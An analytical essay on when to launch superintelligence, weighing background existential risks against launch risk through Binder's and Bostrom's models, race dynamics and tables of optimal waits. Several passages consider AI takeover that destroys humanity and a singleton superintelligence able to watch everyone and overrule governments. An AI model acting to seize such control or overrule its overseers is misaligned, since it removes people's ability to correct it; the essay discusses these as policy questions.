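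Some disasters happen because nobody knew enough. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would be inert. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). A superintelligent physicist would presumably have caught the mistake, but better physics would not have removed the reasons two hostile governments had for building such bombs. Greater intelligence can correct errors of fact, but it is much less clear whether it can make rivals trust each other, or make a government pay for protection it already knows about.

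### Natural disasters and climate change

Natural disasters are the easiest threat for a superintelligence to remove. It could design defences against asteroids, or help people settle other planets so that civilization would outlast the Earth. Humans would have to approve the plans and pay for them, but no country has an interest in letting an asteroid hit. The risk is small, though. By Ord's figures, removing all natural risk would lower λ by only about one part in 740. Asteroid strikes are therefore a poor example for Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which cites them as a threat we may fail to stop if we hamper AI.

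People have known for decades roughly what to do about climate change, and the difficulty has been getting them to do it. Superintelligence could still help by making the solutions cheaper. A government that refuses to replace coal with something expensive may do it once the alternative is cheap, and better machines for removing carbon dioxide would reduce the need for sacrifice. But superintelligence could also make the economy grow so much that waste heat became a new problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C. People would have to agree on a limit to power production, and enforce it, long before it reached that level.

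### Engineered pandemics

The technical possibilities matter much more here, because engineered pathogens make up a large part of most estimates of λ. Persuasion suggests that if AI systems could design a dangerous virus, as people fear, they might also design a universal vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list as defenses far-ultraviolet lamps for indoor spaces, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and systems that identify and track new pathogens. Nielsen passes on a more speculative idea from the biotechnology executive Hannu Rajaniemi, that wearable devices could detect a threat and adjust a person's immune system in real time.

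People would have to install the lamps, fill the warehouses and accept the vaccines, much of it before an attack. They might do so, since a rich society could afford to make its buildings far safer. Nielsen notes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014, and that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property. But fires happen every day, while an engineered pandemic on the scale people fear has not yet happened. Governments neglected pandemic defences even after Covid, which was a much stronger reminder than any forecast.

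Distrust is also part of the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops biological weapons, but such an agreement is very hard to verify. AI could help, for example through inspections that reveal only whether a laboratory has broken the rules. If countries distrust each other only because they can't check compliance, better verification may be enough to make an agreement possible.

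### Nuclear war

Enemies can gain from arms control because both lose if they destroy each other, a point *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that advanced AI could help by monitoring agreements, reducing the misperceptions that lead to war, and letting countries make promises they cannot break. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement between two states, or automated armies built so that they cannot violate one.

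All of this requires governments to sign, to open their arsenals to a machine, and to believe that the machine is not secretly working for the other side. The American-Russian nuclear treaty expired in February 2026. An inability to verify it was not the reason, since the two governments had been counting each other's missiles for decades. Binding promises also carry risks, because a country could use the same technology to commit itself irrevocably to nuclear retaliation, and two countries could lock themselves into a treaty that both came to regret.

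The obvious technical fix, a perfect missile defence, could make war more likely. A state that could shoot down every incoming missile could attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival would have a reason to strike before the defence was ready. Rendall and colleagues report similar worries that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not upset nuclear deterrence but could not make nuclear weapons harmless either, and safety would still depend on agreement. Leaders who wrongly feared a first strike could also be quicker to fire in a crisis.

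The period before superintelligence may be more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that autonomous weapons could disable command systems and nuclear forces very quickly, while a race to build advanced AI would leave less time to negotiate or calm a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the last century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

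### Technologies nobody has invented

According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the best reason to build superintelligence sooner is to have its help with dangerous future technologies. Ord's estimates support the focus on future technologies. He puts the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made threats, and 1 in 50 from other human-made threats. Each estimate is at least twenty times his figure for nuclear war.

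A superintelligence could warn people away from a line of research, or develop a defence against a weapon before anyone builds it. Its advice would help only if people took it. Officials today could get better advice from impartial experts, but they choose advisers largely for loyalty, acquaintance and shared ideology, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe.

A superintelligence would also make dangerous inventions arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a burst of technological progress to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years. They calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. A much bigger industrial base could build nuclear arsenals many times the size of today's, which would make a catastrophic nuclear winter far more likely. So a world that builds superintelligence to protect itself from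 a weapon that would otherwise arrive in the 2100s might face that weapon in the 2040s, with much better advice but less time to act on it.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with people who think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. Those people argue that nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and that an aligned superintelligence can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is limited value, for instance, in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. But they give two reasons why a problem may not be safe to leave to superintelligence.

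People who want to seize a country may be able to do it with AI of intermediate ability, before superintelligence arrives. They would then control the later superintelligence, so others couldn't use it to restore the balance of power.

The other is that the chance to solve a problem may pass early. Suppose two rival powers do not yet know who will build superintelligence first. Both might agree that the winner will share, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to each than a 20% chance of everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to make that agreement. Treaties also take years to negotiate, political leaders stay in office for years, and rules made now about autonomous weapons could determine how large drone armies later become.

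Asteroids pass this test easily, and climate change mostly does, because it is slow. Engineered pandemics do worse, since AI well short of superintelligence may help attackers before the lamps and stockpiles are built. Nuclear war does worst, because the dangerous rivalry comes before superintelligence and the agreements that would contain that rivalry take a long time. For these two threats, superintelligence could reduce only the risk that remains after its launch, and any risk added by the race to build it weakens the survival argument.

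### Why aligned AI may not make the world safe

Nielsen makes the more basic objection that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes, and that no amount of work on the AI itself can separate the good uses from the bad. Making a virus that delivers a gene therapy requires learning how viruses spread and evade the immune system, and the same knowledge would help somebody make a plague.

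Nielsen's example is Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. For safety, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at producing human viruses. But they acknowledge that further training might undo this protection, and they released the model openly. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to give far more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen adds that even if every safeguard worked, armies and some companies would build versions without them.

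Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. Societies instead control fire with building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades, which Nielsen would call aligning the world outside the match. Companies pay for well-behaved AI because customers want it, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against harms that appear slowly or fall on strangers. Alignment work might therefore make things worse, by making powerful AI easier to sell and speeding up the discovery of dangerous technologies.

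Defenders of alignment reply that Nielsen underrates what an aligned superintelligence could do. It might refuse to develop anything that human institutions cannot handle, and stop others from developing it too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that the first aligned superintelligence could become a "singleton", a single power with no rival, after which a hostile system built later would probably pose little risk. Such a system would not lose interest, be voted out or lose its funding, so it could give more lasting protection than any human institution.

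The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many superintelligences there will be and how much the first one would be allowed to do. Nielsen's evidence comes from open models that anyone can copy and alter, so it is much less relevant to a single system that can prevent copies. But a system able to stop every dangerous project on Earth would have to watch everyone and overrule governments, which would surely resist. A weaker system that only gave advice would avoid that conflict, but people could ignore its advice. Either system would also have to detect each danger in time. People sometimes do, as with mirror bacteria, but the designers of the 1954 bomb did not.

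### Power in the hands of a few

An AI that obeys orders perfectly is dangerous if the wrong person gives them. Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with an automated army and civil service would need hardly any supporters. The regime could also store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce from that copy, so that loyalty never faded over the generations. If such a regime ruled the whole world, the result could be an existential catastrophe, even if the AI worked exactly as its owners intended.

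This danger is hard to avoid because it comes from the same tools that would provide protection. Surveillance that finds a group making a plague can also find dissidents. Nielsen observes that surveillance has been important in making nearly everything safer, including fire, aviation and nuclear materials, and that it always gives power to whoever is watching. He hopes for methods that limit the watchers by design. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests without decrypting them, and inspectors could confirm facts about a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system on such principles.

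Developers could reduce the danger by training AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, even its owner. But somebody has to decide when the AI should refuse. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a president gives an order that may violate the constitution, and the developers must have decided in advance how sure the AI needs to be before it disobeys.

### Whether narrower tools would be enough

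Much of the protection described so far does not obviously need superintelligence. Vaccines, air disinfection and disease detection already exist, and specialized AI could improve them. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the choice between building superintelligence "now or never" a false dichotomy. They want people to pursue cures through biomedical research and narrow AI, and to build superintelligence only after taking the time to do it properly. Their proposed ban would leave today's chatbots in place. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the same website, they also support exceptions for medical AI if it is overseen and lacks "dangerous generality".

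*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* (If Anyone Builds It) accepts that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats, but points out that investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses. If that is right, ordinary defences have a better chance of keeping up with plagues than with AI.

Their proposal is strongest for pandemics and weakest for nuclear war, which has no equivalent of a vaccine and where the obstacle is distrust. AI could assist inspectors without being superintelligent, but governments would still have to let the inspectors in. Nielsen's objection also applies to narrow tools. A model that only designs viruses is about as narrow as AI gets, and it could be among the most dangerous. Governments would have to avoid general intelligence and also choose tools that favour defence.

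Critics of these measures say that imperfect defences only delay a catastrophe, while an aligned superintelligence could end the danger for good. If defences halved Ord's λ of 0.077% a year, humanity could expect to last about 2,600 years instead of 1,300, and would still probably destroy itself eventually. But people could use the extra 1,300 years to make superintelligence safer. The criticism also applies to any superintelligence that leaves some risk behind. A superintelligence would have to remove practically all the risk permanently to do something that narrower tools could not.

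### The fraction of background risk removed

One number can sum up these judgements. Let λ₁ be the yearly probability of existential catastrophe after a successful launch, from any cause. Then the fraction of background risk that superintelligence removes is

f = 1 − λ₁/λ

If f is 1, no risk remains. If f is 0, superintelligence has made no difference, and if f is negative, the world is more dangerous than before, even though the launch went well.

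One can estimate f by multiplying each threat's share of λ by the fraction of that threat which superintelligence would remove, adding up the results, and subtracting any new yearly risk as a fraction of λ. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would remove all risk from natural hazards such as asteroids, 90% of the risk from pathogens and 30% of the risk from nuclear war. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought engineered pathogens were the largest non-AI threat, and their figures give an f of about 0.69. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was by far the largest, and their figures give an f of only 0.41. Both calculations leave out threats that the tournament did not ask about. So two people could agree about what superintelligence can do and still disagree about f, because one of them worries more about nuclear war, a danger that depends on trust.

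If new dangers such as permanent tyranny and faster weapons research added a yearly risk half as large as λ, the specialists' 0.69 would fall to 0.19 and the superforecasters' 0.41 would fall to −0.09. A burst of danger in the first years after a launch happens only once, so it belongs in the transition risk p. Including it in f as well would count it twice.

How precisely we need to know f depends on how far ahead we look. At Ord's rate, raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower the risk over the next century by only about 0.7 percentage points, but it would lengthen humanity's expected future from 13,000 years to 130,000. A superintelligence that removes most of the risk can therefore be enough for someone who cares mainly about the coming century. Someone who cares about the very long future needs to know whether it would remove nearly all of the risk, and that is where there is the least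 evidence.

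## How much risk the survival of humanity could justify

On the impersonal view, the best time to launch superintelligence is the one that gives humanity the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe altogether. Binder's 2021 model calculates that time under three generous assumptions: a successful launch removes all remaining risk (f = 1), a failed one ends humanity, and every successful future is equally good. Few other analyses are available for comparison. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive, and he warns in an opening note that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

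### The best moment to launch

To succeed at time t, humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. If the background risk λ is constant, the chance of success is

S(t) = e^(−λt) · (1 − p(t))

Waiting slightly longer changes this chance at the rate

S′(t) = e^(−λt) · [−p′(t) − λ(1 − p(t))]

Here p′(t) is the rate at which transition risk changes, which is negative while safety improves. The first term in the square brackets is the gain from waiting, which is the fall in transition risk. The second is the loss from waiting, which is a little smaller than λ because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. Waiting makes sense while the gain exceeds the loss, so the best time to launch is when −p′ = λ(1 − p).

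If transition risk falls exponentially, p = p0 · e^(−kt), then −p′ = kp. The condition becomes kp = λ(1 − p), which gives

p = λ/(λ + k)

This is the highest transition risk worth accepting. If launching today would be riskier, humanity should wait until the risk falls to this level. Otherwise, it should launch at once. The starting risk p0 does not appear in the formula, so a higher p0 means a longer wait but does not change how much risk is worth accepting at launch.

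Suppose the risk from launching, p, starts at a p0 of 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that k is 0.105. If the risk to humanity's survival while it waits, λ, is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when p has fallen to about 0.9%. Humanity then has a 97% chance of surviving the wait and a 99% chance of surviving the launch, for an overall chance of about 96%, compared with 80% for launching today. If λ is 1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 8 years, when p is about 8.7%, and the overall chance of survival is about 84%.

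The table adds two estimates of λ from earlier: 0.008%, the higher of the two rates derived from the superforecasters' answers, and 0.077%, derived from Ord's estimates. It also shows what happens if safety improves more slowly. All rows start from a p0 of 20%.

| Background risk a year | If transition risk falls 10% a year | If transition risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | Launch at 0.08% after 53 years; over 99% chance of success | Launch at 0.8% after 322 years; 97% |
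| 0.077% | Launch at 0.7% after 31 years; 97% | Launch at 7% after 103 years; 86% |
| 0.1% | Launch at 0.9% after 29 years; 96% | Launch at 9% after 79 years; 84% |
| 1% | Launch at 8.7% after 8 years; 84% | Launch at once at 20%; 80% |

If safety improves slowly, humanity should wait longer and still accept more risk, unless λ is so high that waiting is not worthwhile. For a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if k, the yearly rate at which safety improves, is more than four times λ. That means at least 0.4% a year if λ is 0.1%, and about 4% a year if λ is 1%.

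The exact date matters much less than the decision to wait. At a λ of 0.1% and progress of 10% a year, launching ten years before or after the best moment is less than one percentage point worse than launching at that moment, while launching today is sixteen points worse.

### Whether any gamble is better than never building

If λ stays constant forever, humanity's chance of surviving without superintelligence shrinks towards zero. Binder concluded that humanity should then launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, since even a 1% chance of success is better than none. The same holds if λ varies but never drops below some fixed level above zero. This would take a long time to matter, since with λ at 0.1% a year, the chance of survival takes about 4,600 years to fall to 1%.

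Being better than never launching is also a low standard for launching now. If the transition risk were 99% today, safety improved by 10% a year and λ were 0.1%, waiting 44 years to launch would give a 95% chance of overall success, which is far better than launching today.

The conclusion fails if the yearly risk λ can fall by other means. Suppose λ starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% each year. All future yearly risks then add up to about 0.1, so the chance of surviving them all is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Launching at a transition risk above 10% would be worse than never launching. If Ord's rate lasted only two centuries, the limit on transition risk would be 14%.

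Ord calls this condition existential security, which *What is existential security* explains as existential risk that is low and stays low. The yearly risk must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable. A slow fall may not be enough. If the yearly risk halved only each time the elapsed time doubled, the years from 200 to 400 would add as much risk as the years from 100 to 200. Every later doubling would add the same amount again, so catastrophe would eventually be certain.

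Nobody knows whether humanity can reach existential security without superintelligent AI, but even a modest chance that it can rules out launching at very high risk. A person who puts that chance at 30% should not prefer an immediate launch to never launching if the transition risk is above 70%.

### A test for building now or never

Sometimes people argue as though waiting were impossible, and humanity had to build superintelligence now or give it up for good. The comparison is then simple for anyone who cares about the next H years. Without superintelligence, the chance of surviving them is e^(−λH). With it, humanity must survive the launch and then whatever background risk remains, so the chance is (1 − p) · e^(−(1−f)λH). Launching is the better choice if

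p < 1 − e^(−fλH)

For example, if λ is 0.1%, H is a century and superintelligence would remove nine-tenths of background risk, the limit is about 8.6%. All three inputs are made up. With Ord's λ, the limit would be 6.7%, and with the superforecasters' 0.008%, it would be 0.7%. If superintelligence removed only half the background risk, the original 8.6% would fall to 4.9%. If f is negative, no transition risk is low enough.

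The horizon matters even more. Over a thousand years instead of a hundred, the limit rises from 8.6% to 59%. Over very long horizons the test can mislead, because it may compare two minute chances of survival. An alternative is to compare humanity's expected lifespan, which is 1/λ years without superintelligence and (1 − p)/((1 − f)λ) years with it. Launching is then better whenever p is less than f, so with f still at 0.9 the limit is 90%. Two people may therefore agree about every fact even if one accepts a 5% risk for the sake of the coming century and the other accepts an 80% risk for the sake of the distant future. The second, however, also has to believe that λ would stay constant for thousands of years if nobody built superintelligence.

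### Dangers that arrive with new technology

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* separates steady dangers from those that arrive with new technologies, a distinction that a constant λ cannot capture. It starts from a guess that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This lies between perhaps 90%, if nobody had worked on alignment, and Ord's 10%, which assumes a great deal of work. The paper supposes that each further year of alignment research lowers this risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years.

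By Ord's figures, steady dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003% of risk a year, roughly 300 times less than a year of research removes. If these were the only dangers, according to the paper, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without building up much risk. But engineered pandemics and other new technologies carry a risk of about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. The paper therefore concludes that there may be a case for haste if these risks exceed the risk from AI or are growing.

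However, comparing total risks does not show when to launch. If research cannot reduce the transition risk, even a 50% risk is no reason to wait, but if research removes two percentage points a year, a 5% risk may be a good reason to wait. Spread over a century, 8% comes to less than 0.1 points a year, so on the paper's figures another year of research removes more than ten times the risk that the delay adds. Waiting the full fifty years would give about a 96% chance of success, compared with 50% for launching in 2022.

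That result depends on steady progress, but the paper predicts that returns will diminish at some point. If transition risk instead fell by 2% of its remaining level each year, the first year would still remove one percentage point, but each later year would remove less than the one before. The best wait would grow to about 124 years, and the chance of success would be 86%.

A known future danger can also justify hurrying. In the earlier example with a λ of 0.1%, suppose that a new weapon will arrive in ten years, and that a superintelligence launched before then could make it harmless. Launching just in time gives a 92% chance of success. Waiting for the original date gives 96%, multiplied by the chance of surviving the weapon's arrival. Launching early is better only if the weapon has more than about a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. For comparison, Ord's estimate for engineered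 pandemics over the whole century is 3.3%. Some future weapon could be worse, but anyone who wants to launch early for this reason has to say roughly when the weapon will arrive and why slowing its development would not work.

### Why lost time matters so little

In Binder's model, a year of delay is harmful only because something might destroy humanity during that year. But if the future will be good, reaching it late also seems to be a loss. Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of that loss in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

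Bostrom concluded that this is an argument for putting safety before speed, though it seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

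This does not mean humanity should wait ten million years, because at a λ of 0.1% it would almost certainly die out long before then. The 29-year wait in the example loses about 0.000003% of a billion-year future, but it also adds 2.9 percentage points of background risk, an expected loss about a million times greater. The essay therefore justifies leaving lost time out of the calculation, but not leaving out λ.

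Bostrom's figure of ten million years also assumes that a successful launch would make the future secure. Harris, in *Summary*, reports Thorstad's point that safety is worth less if the future would still be risky. If superintelligence cut λ from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years after a successful launch. One percentage point of safety would then be worth a hundred years, which is still a great deal but a hundred thousand times less than Bostrom's figure.

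*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, raises a different objection. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might settle the galaxies themselves. The post therefore regards an AI takeover as a disaster for eight billion people, but not as the loss of an astronomically large future. It supports delaying AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one. At a λ of 0.1%, the ten-year delay would roughly break even on the impersonal view too, because it adds about one percentage point of background risk.

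The objection's effect on the best launch date depends on how valuable an AI civilization would be. Let v be its value as a fraction of the value of a successful human future. A failed launch then loses only the fraction 1 − v, and the highest acceptable transition risk becomes λ/((λ + k)(1 − v)). The best wait in the example falls from 29 years to 22 if v is one half, and to 7 if v is 0.9. Humanity should launch at once only if v is above about 0.95. People who think that AI systems would have no conscious experience should set v close to zero. The post's author thinks this view rests on a confusion about consciousness, and would set v much higher.

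Binder's model leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering, but the same formula can include them. If a failed launch would on average be as bad as a successful one is good, v is −1 and the best wait grows to about 36 years. Successful launches may also differ in value. One that leaves a few people in charge of everyone else might count as survival but be much worse than one that leaves humanity free. Binder's formula gives a launch date that is too early if waiting would lead to a better kind of success as well as a safer launch, and too late if waiting would help would-be dictators.

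### Governments and companies that would launch sooner

Binder warned that the people who decide may accept more risk than is good for humanity. A nuclear war could destroy a government while leaving billions of people alive, so a government that cares most about its own survival will use a higher λ than humanity should. If it puts its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, it will launch at a transition risk of 8.7%. If humanity's λ is 0.1%, it would be best for humanity to launch at a transition risk of 0.9%. In the worked example, the government's choice would lower humanity's chance of success from 96% to 91%.

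This led Binder to worry that safety research could increase the total risk. Suppose transition risk is 12%, and somebody publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%. The government now launches, although humanity would have been better off waiting, so the total risk may have risen even though the launch is safer. But this happens only if something would otherwise have held the government back, such as a treaty or a halt in safety progress. If transition risk was already falling by 10% a year, the government would have launched about three years later at 8.7%, and the technique only makes the launch earlier and slightly safer.

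Binder's model also has a single decision-maker, who can wait without worrying that someone else will go first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence once the market is large enough, even though its expected value to them is negative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why greater danger might not slow such a race. If a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, no matter who launched, that harm cancels out when each competitor compares launching first with launching second.

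That reasoning is strongest when a rival will launch no matter what anyone else does. If holding back could prevent a launch altogether, the danger becomes a reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that states may prefer to pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and that a front-runner with a high chance of winning may pause as well. States are more likely to keep racing out of fear of each other when they are nearly level.

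Competition can matter more than the exact choice of launch date. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories whose race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they coordinate, they cut research on new capabilities almost to zero, and the chance falls to 4%. In a version where the last stage of development takes 36 months at full speed, coordination extends it to 84 months. If the laboratories can delay by only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in that version is 43%. The 75% is an assumption, so these figures show how much competition could matter under pessimistic beliefs about AI, but they are not evidence that those beliefs are right.

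### Deciding with uncertain numbers

Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites 75% from the AI Futures Project for a very fast transition, 25% by 2100 from a group of forecasters, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These are answers to somewhat different questions, but setting p0 to 5% and 75% in the example with a λ of 0.1% gives best waits of 16 and 42 years. So two people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of fifteen could both oppose a launch in the next decade.

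The rate of safety progress is harder to estimate, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. He also corrects an assumption that makes waiting look too cheap. AI systems already in use may be dangerous themselves, so a pause does not stop the clock on AI risk. His rule for the value of one more month of waiting, in a version of Binder's condition, is

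v = mA − w

Here v is the net reduction in danger, no longer the value of an AI civilization. m is the rate at which a month of research removes later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from AI that already exists. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, so if the total is A, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−A).

In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months. At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, waiting a month is worth about 0.117, and a twelve-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%. By month 16, waiting does more harm than good, because the existing AI is already very dangerous and little of the danger is still to come. Gan took the 40% from the AI Futures Project and chose m to produce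 it, so the scenario isn't evidence that research is this productive. But it shows why the background risk in Binder's formula may have to rise as AI improves, even if nobody launches superintelligence.

If λ is low, a person can favour waiting without being confident about k. In the first example, suppose humanity commits itself to waiting 29 years. The chance of success falls from 80% to 78% if safety research achieves nothing in that time, and rises to 96% if research goes as hoped. The wait is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-eight chance that research will go as hoped. At a λ of 1%, the best wait of 8 years lowers the chance of success by six points if research fails and raises it by about four if research succeeds, so one would need to be about 58% confident that research will succeed. Humanity could also stop waiting early if research was plainly getting nowhere,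 which would lower both thresholds.

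## How the answer changes when only people now alive count

On the person-affecting view, waiting for safer superintelligence means losing lives every day, because people now alive keep dying of age and disease. Bostrom works out the consequences in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he notes that about 170,000 people die each day. He answers the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

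Bostrom compares AI development to a patient with severe heart disease considering surgery, which he thinks is a better comparison than Russian roulette, the one critics often use. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, with a daily risk of death that slowly grows. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, if the patient lives that long.

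The comparison with surgery is incomplete because a patient who dies leaves children and friends behind, while a failed launch of superintelligent AI could kill them too and prevent all later generations. Bostrom excludes later generations on purpose, and he warns that the best timing overall also depends on other factors.

### Why a 97% risk could still lengthen lives

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would end ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by that rate, so people would live about 1,400 years on average.

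If a launch kills everyone with probability p and otherwise succeeds, people can expect to live (1 − p) · 1,400 more years. That is better than 40 years if

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

The limit is so high because success would make the average remaining life 35 times as long. If better medicine added only 20 years, so that people lived 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today. Unequal access to treatment would lower the limit only slightly. If only half of the survivors got the 1,400 years and the rest got the usual 40, the average would be 720 years and the limit would be 94%.

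### When existing people should want a launch

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a successful launch and m1 the rate after it, so that m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%, and m1 = 1/1,400. If the launch comes after t years, a person alive now can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) · (1 − p(t))/m1

years. The first term is life before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. If transition risk falls exponentially at the rate k, the best moment comes when

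p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

If the risk is already below this level, existing people do best with an immediate launch.

In the running example, transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If only people now alive count, the formula gives a best wait of about eight months, with a risk at launch of 18.6%. On the impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait was 29 years and the risk at launch was 0.9%. The table shows how each choice rates under the other view.

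| Time of launch | Expected remaining life of a person alive now | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,120 years | 80% |
| After 8 months | 1,121 years | 81% |
| After 10 years | 1,023 years | 92% |
| After 29 years | 692 years | 96% |

For existing people, the eight-month wait is hardly better than no wait. If the wait were 29 years, they would lose more than a third of their expected lives, because about half of them would die before it ended at a death rate of 2.5% a year. With a ten-year wait, they would lose about 9%, and humanity would still get most of the extra safety.

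The two formulas are nearly the same. Because m1 is tiny, Bostrom's limit is close to m0/(m0 + k), which is the impersonal limit λ/(λ + k) with the ordinary death rate in place of background risk. The answers differ so much because the death rate, 2.5%, is 25 times the background risk, 0.1%.

The short wait therefore comes from ordinary death, not existential threats. With no background risk, the best wait would still be eight months, and adding a λ of 0.1% only shortens it to about four. If doctors cured ageing without superintelligence, so that everyone already had a death rate of 1/1,400, and the λ of 0.1% remained, the best wait for existing people would be 29 years, the same as on the impersonal view. So anyone who wants an early launch because of Bostrom's figures is relying on the argument from benefits, and the survival argument adds very little to it.

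Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. He does not estimate how likely such progress is. Several readers reasonably complained about this, because a cure for ageing would change the answer more than most of the factors he does quantify.

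The model's death rate is also too high. In a world of 8.2 billion people, 2.5% a year would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. A constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die in old age, so fewer will die in the next few years than the model implies. The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year. With that rate, the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years and a risk at launch of about 6%. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. It is still far shorter than 29 years, but much longer than a few months.

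### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds considerations, some of which lengthen the best wait and some of which shorten it. This table gives the waits he finds best when transition risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
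| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Moderate aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. Success would bring less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls to 44%, from the 97% that applies if people value distant years as much as next year.

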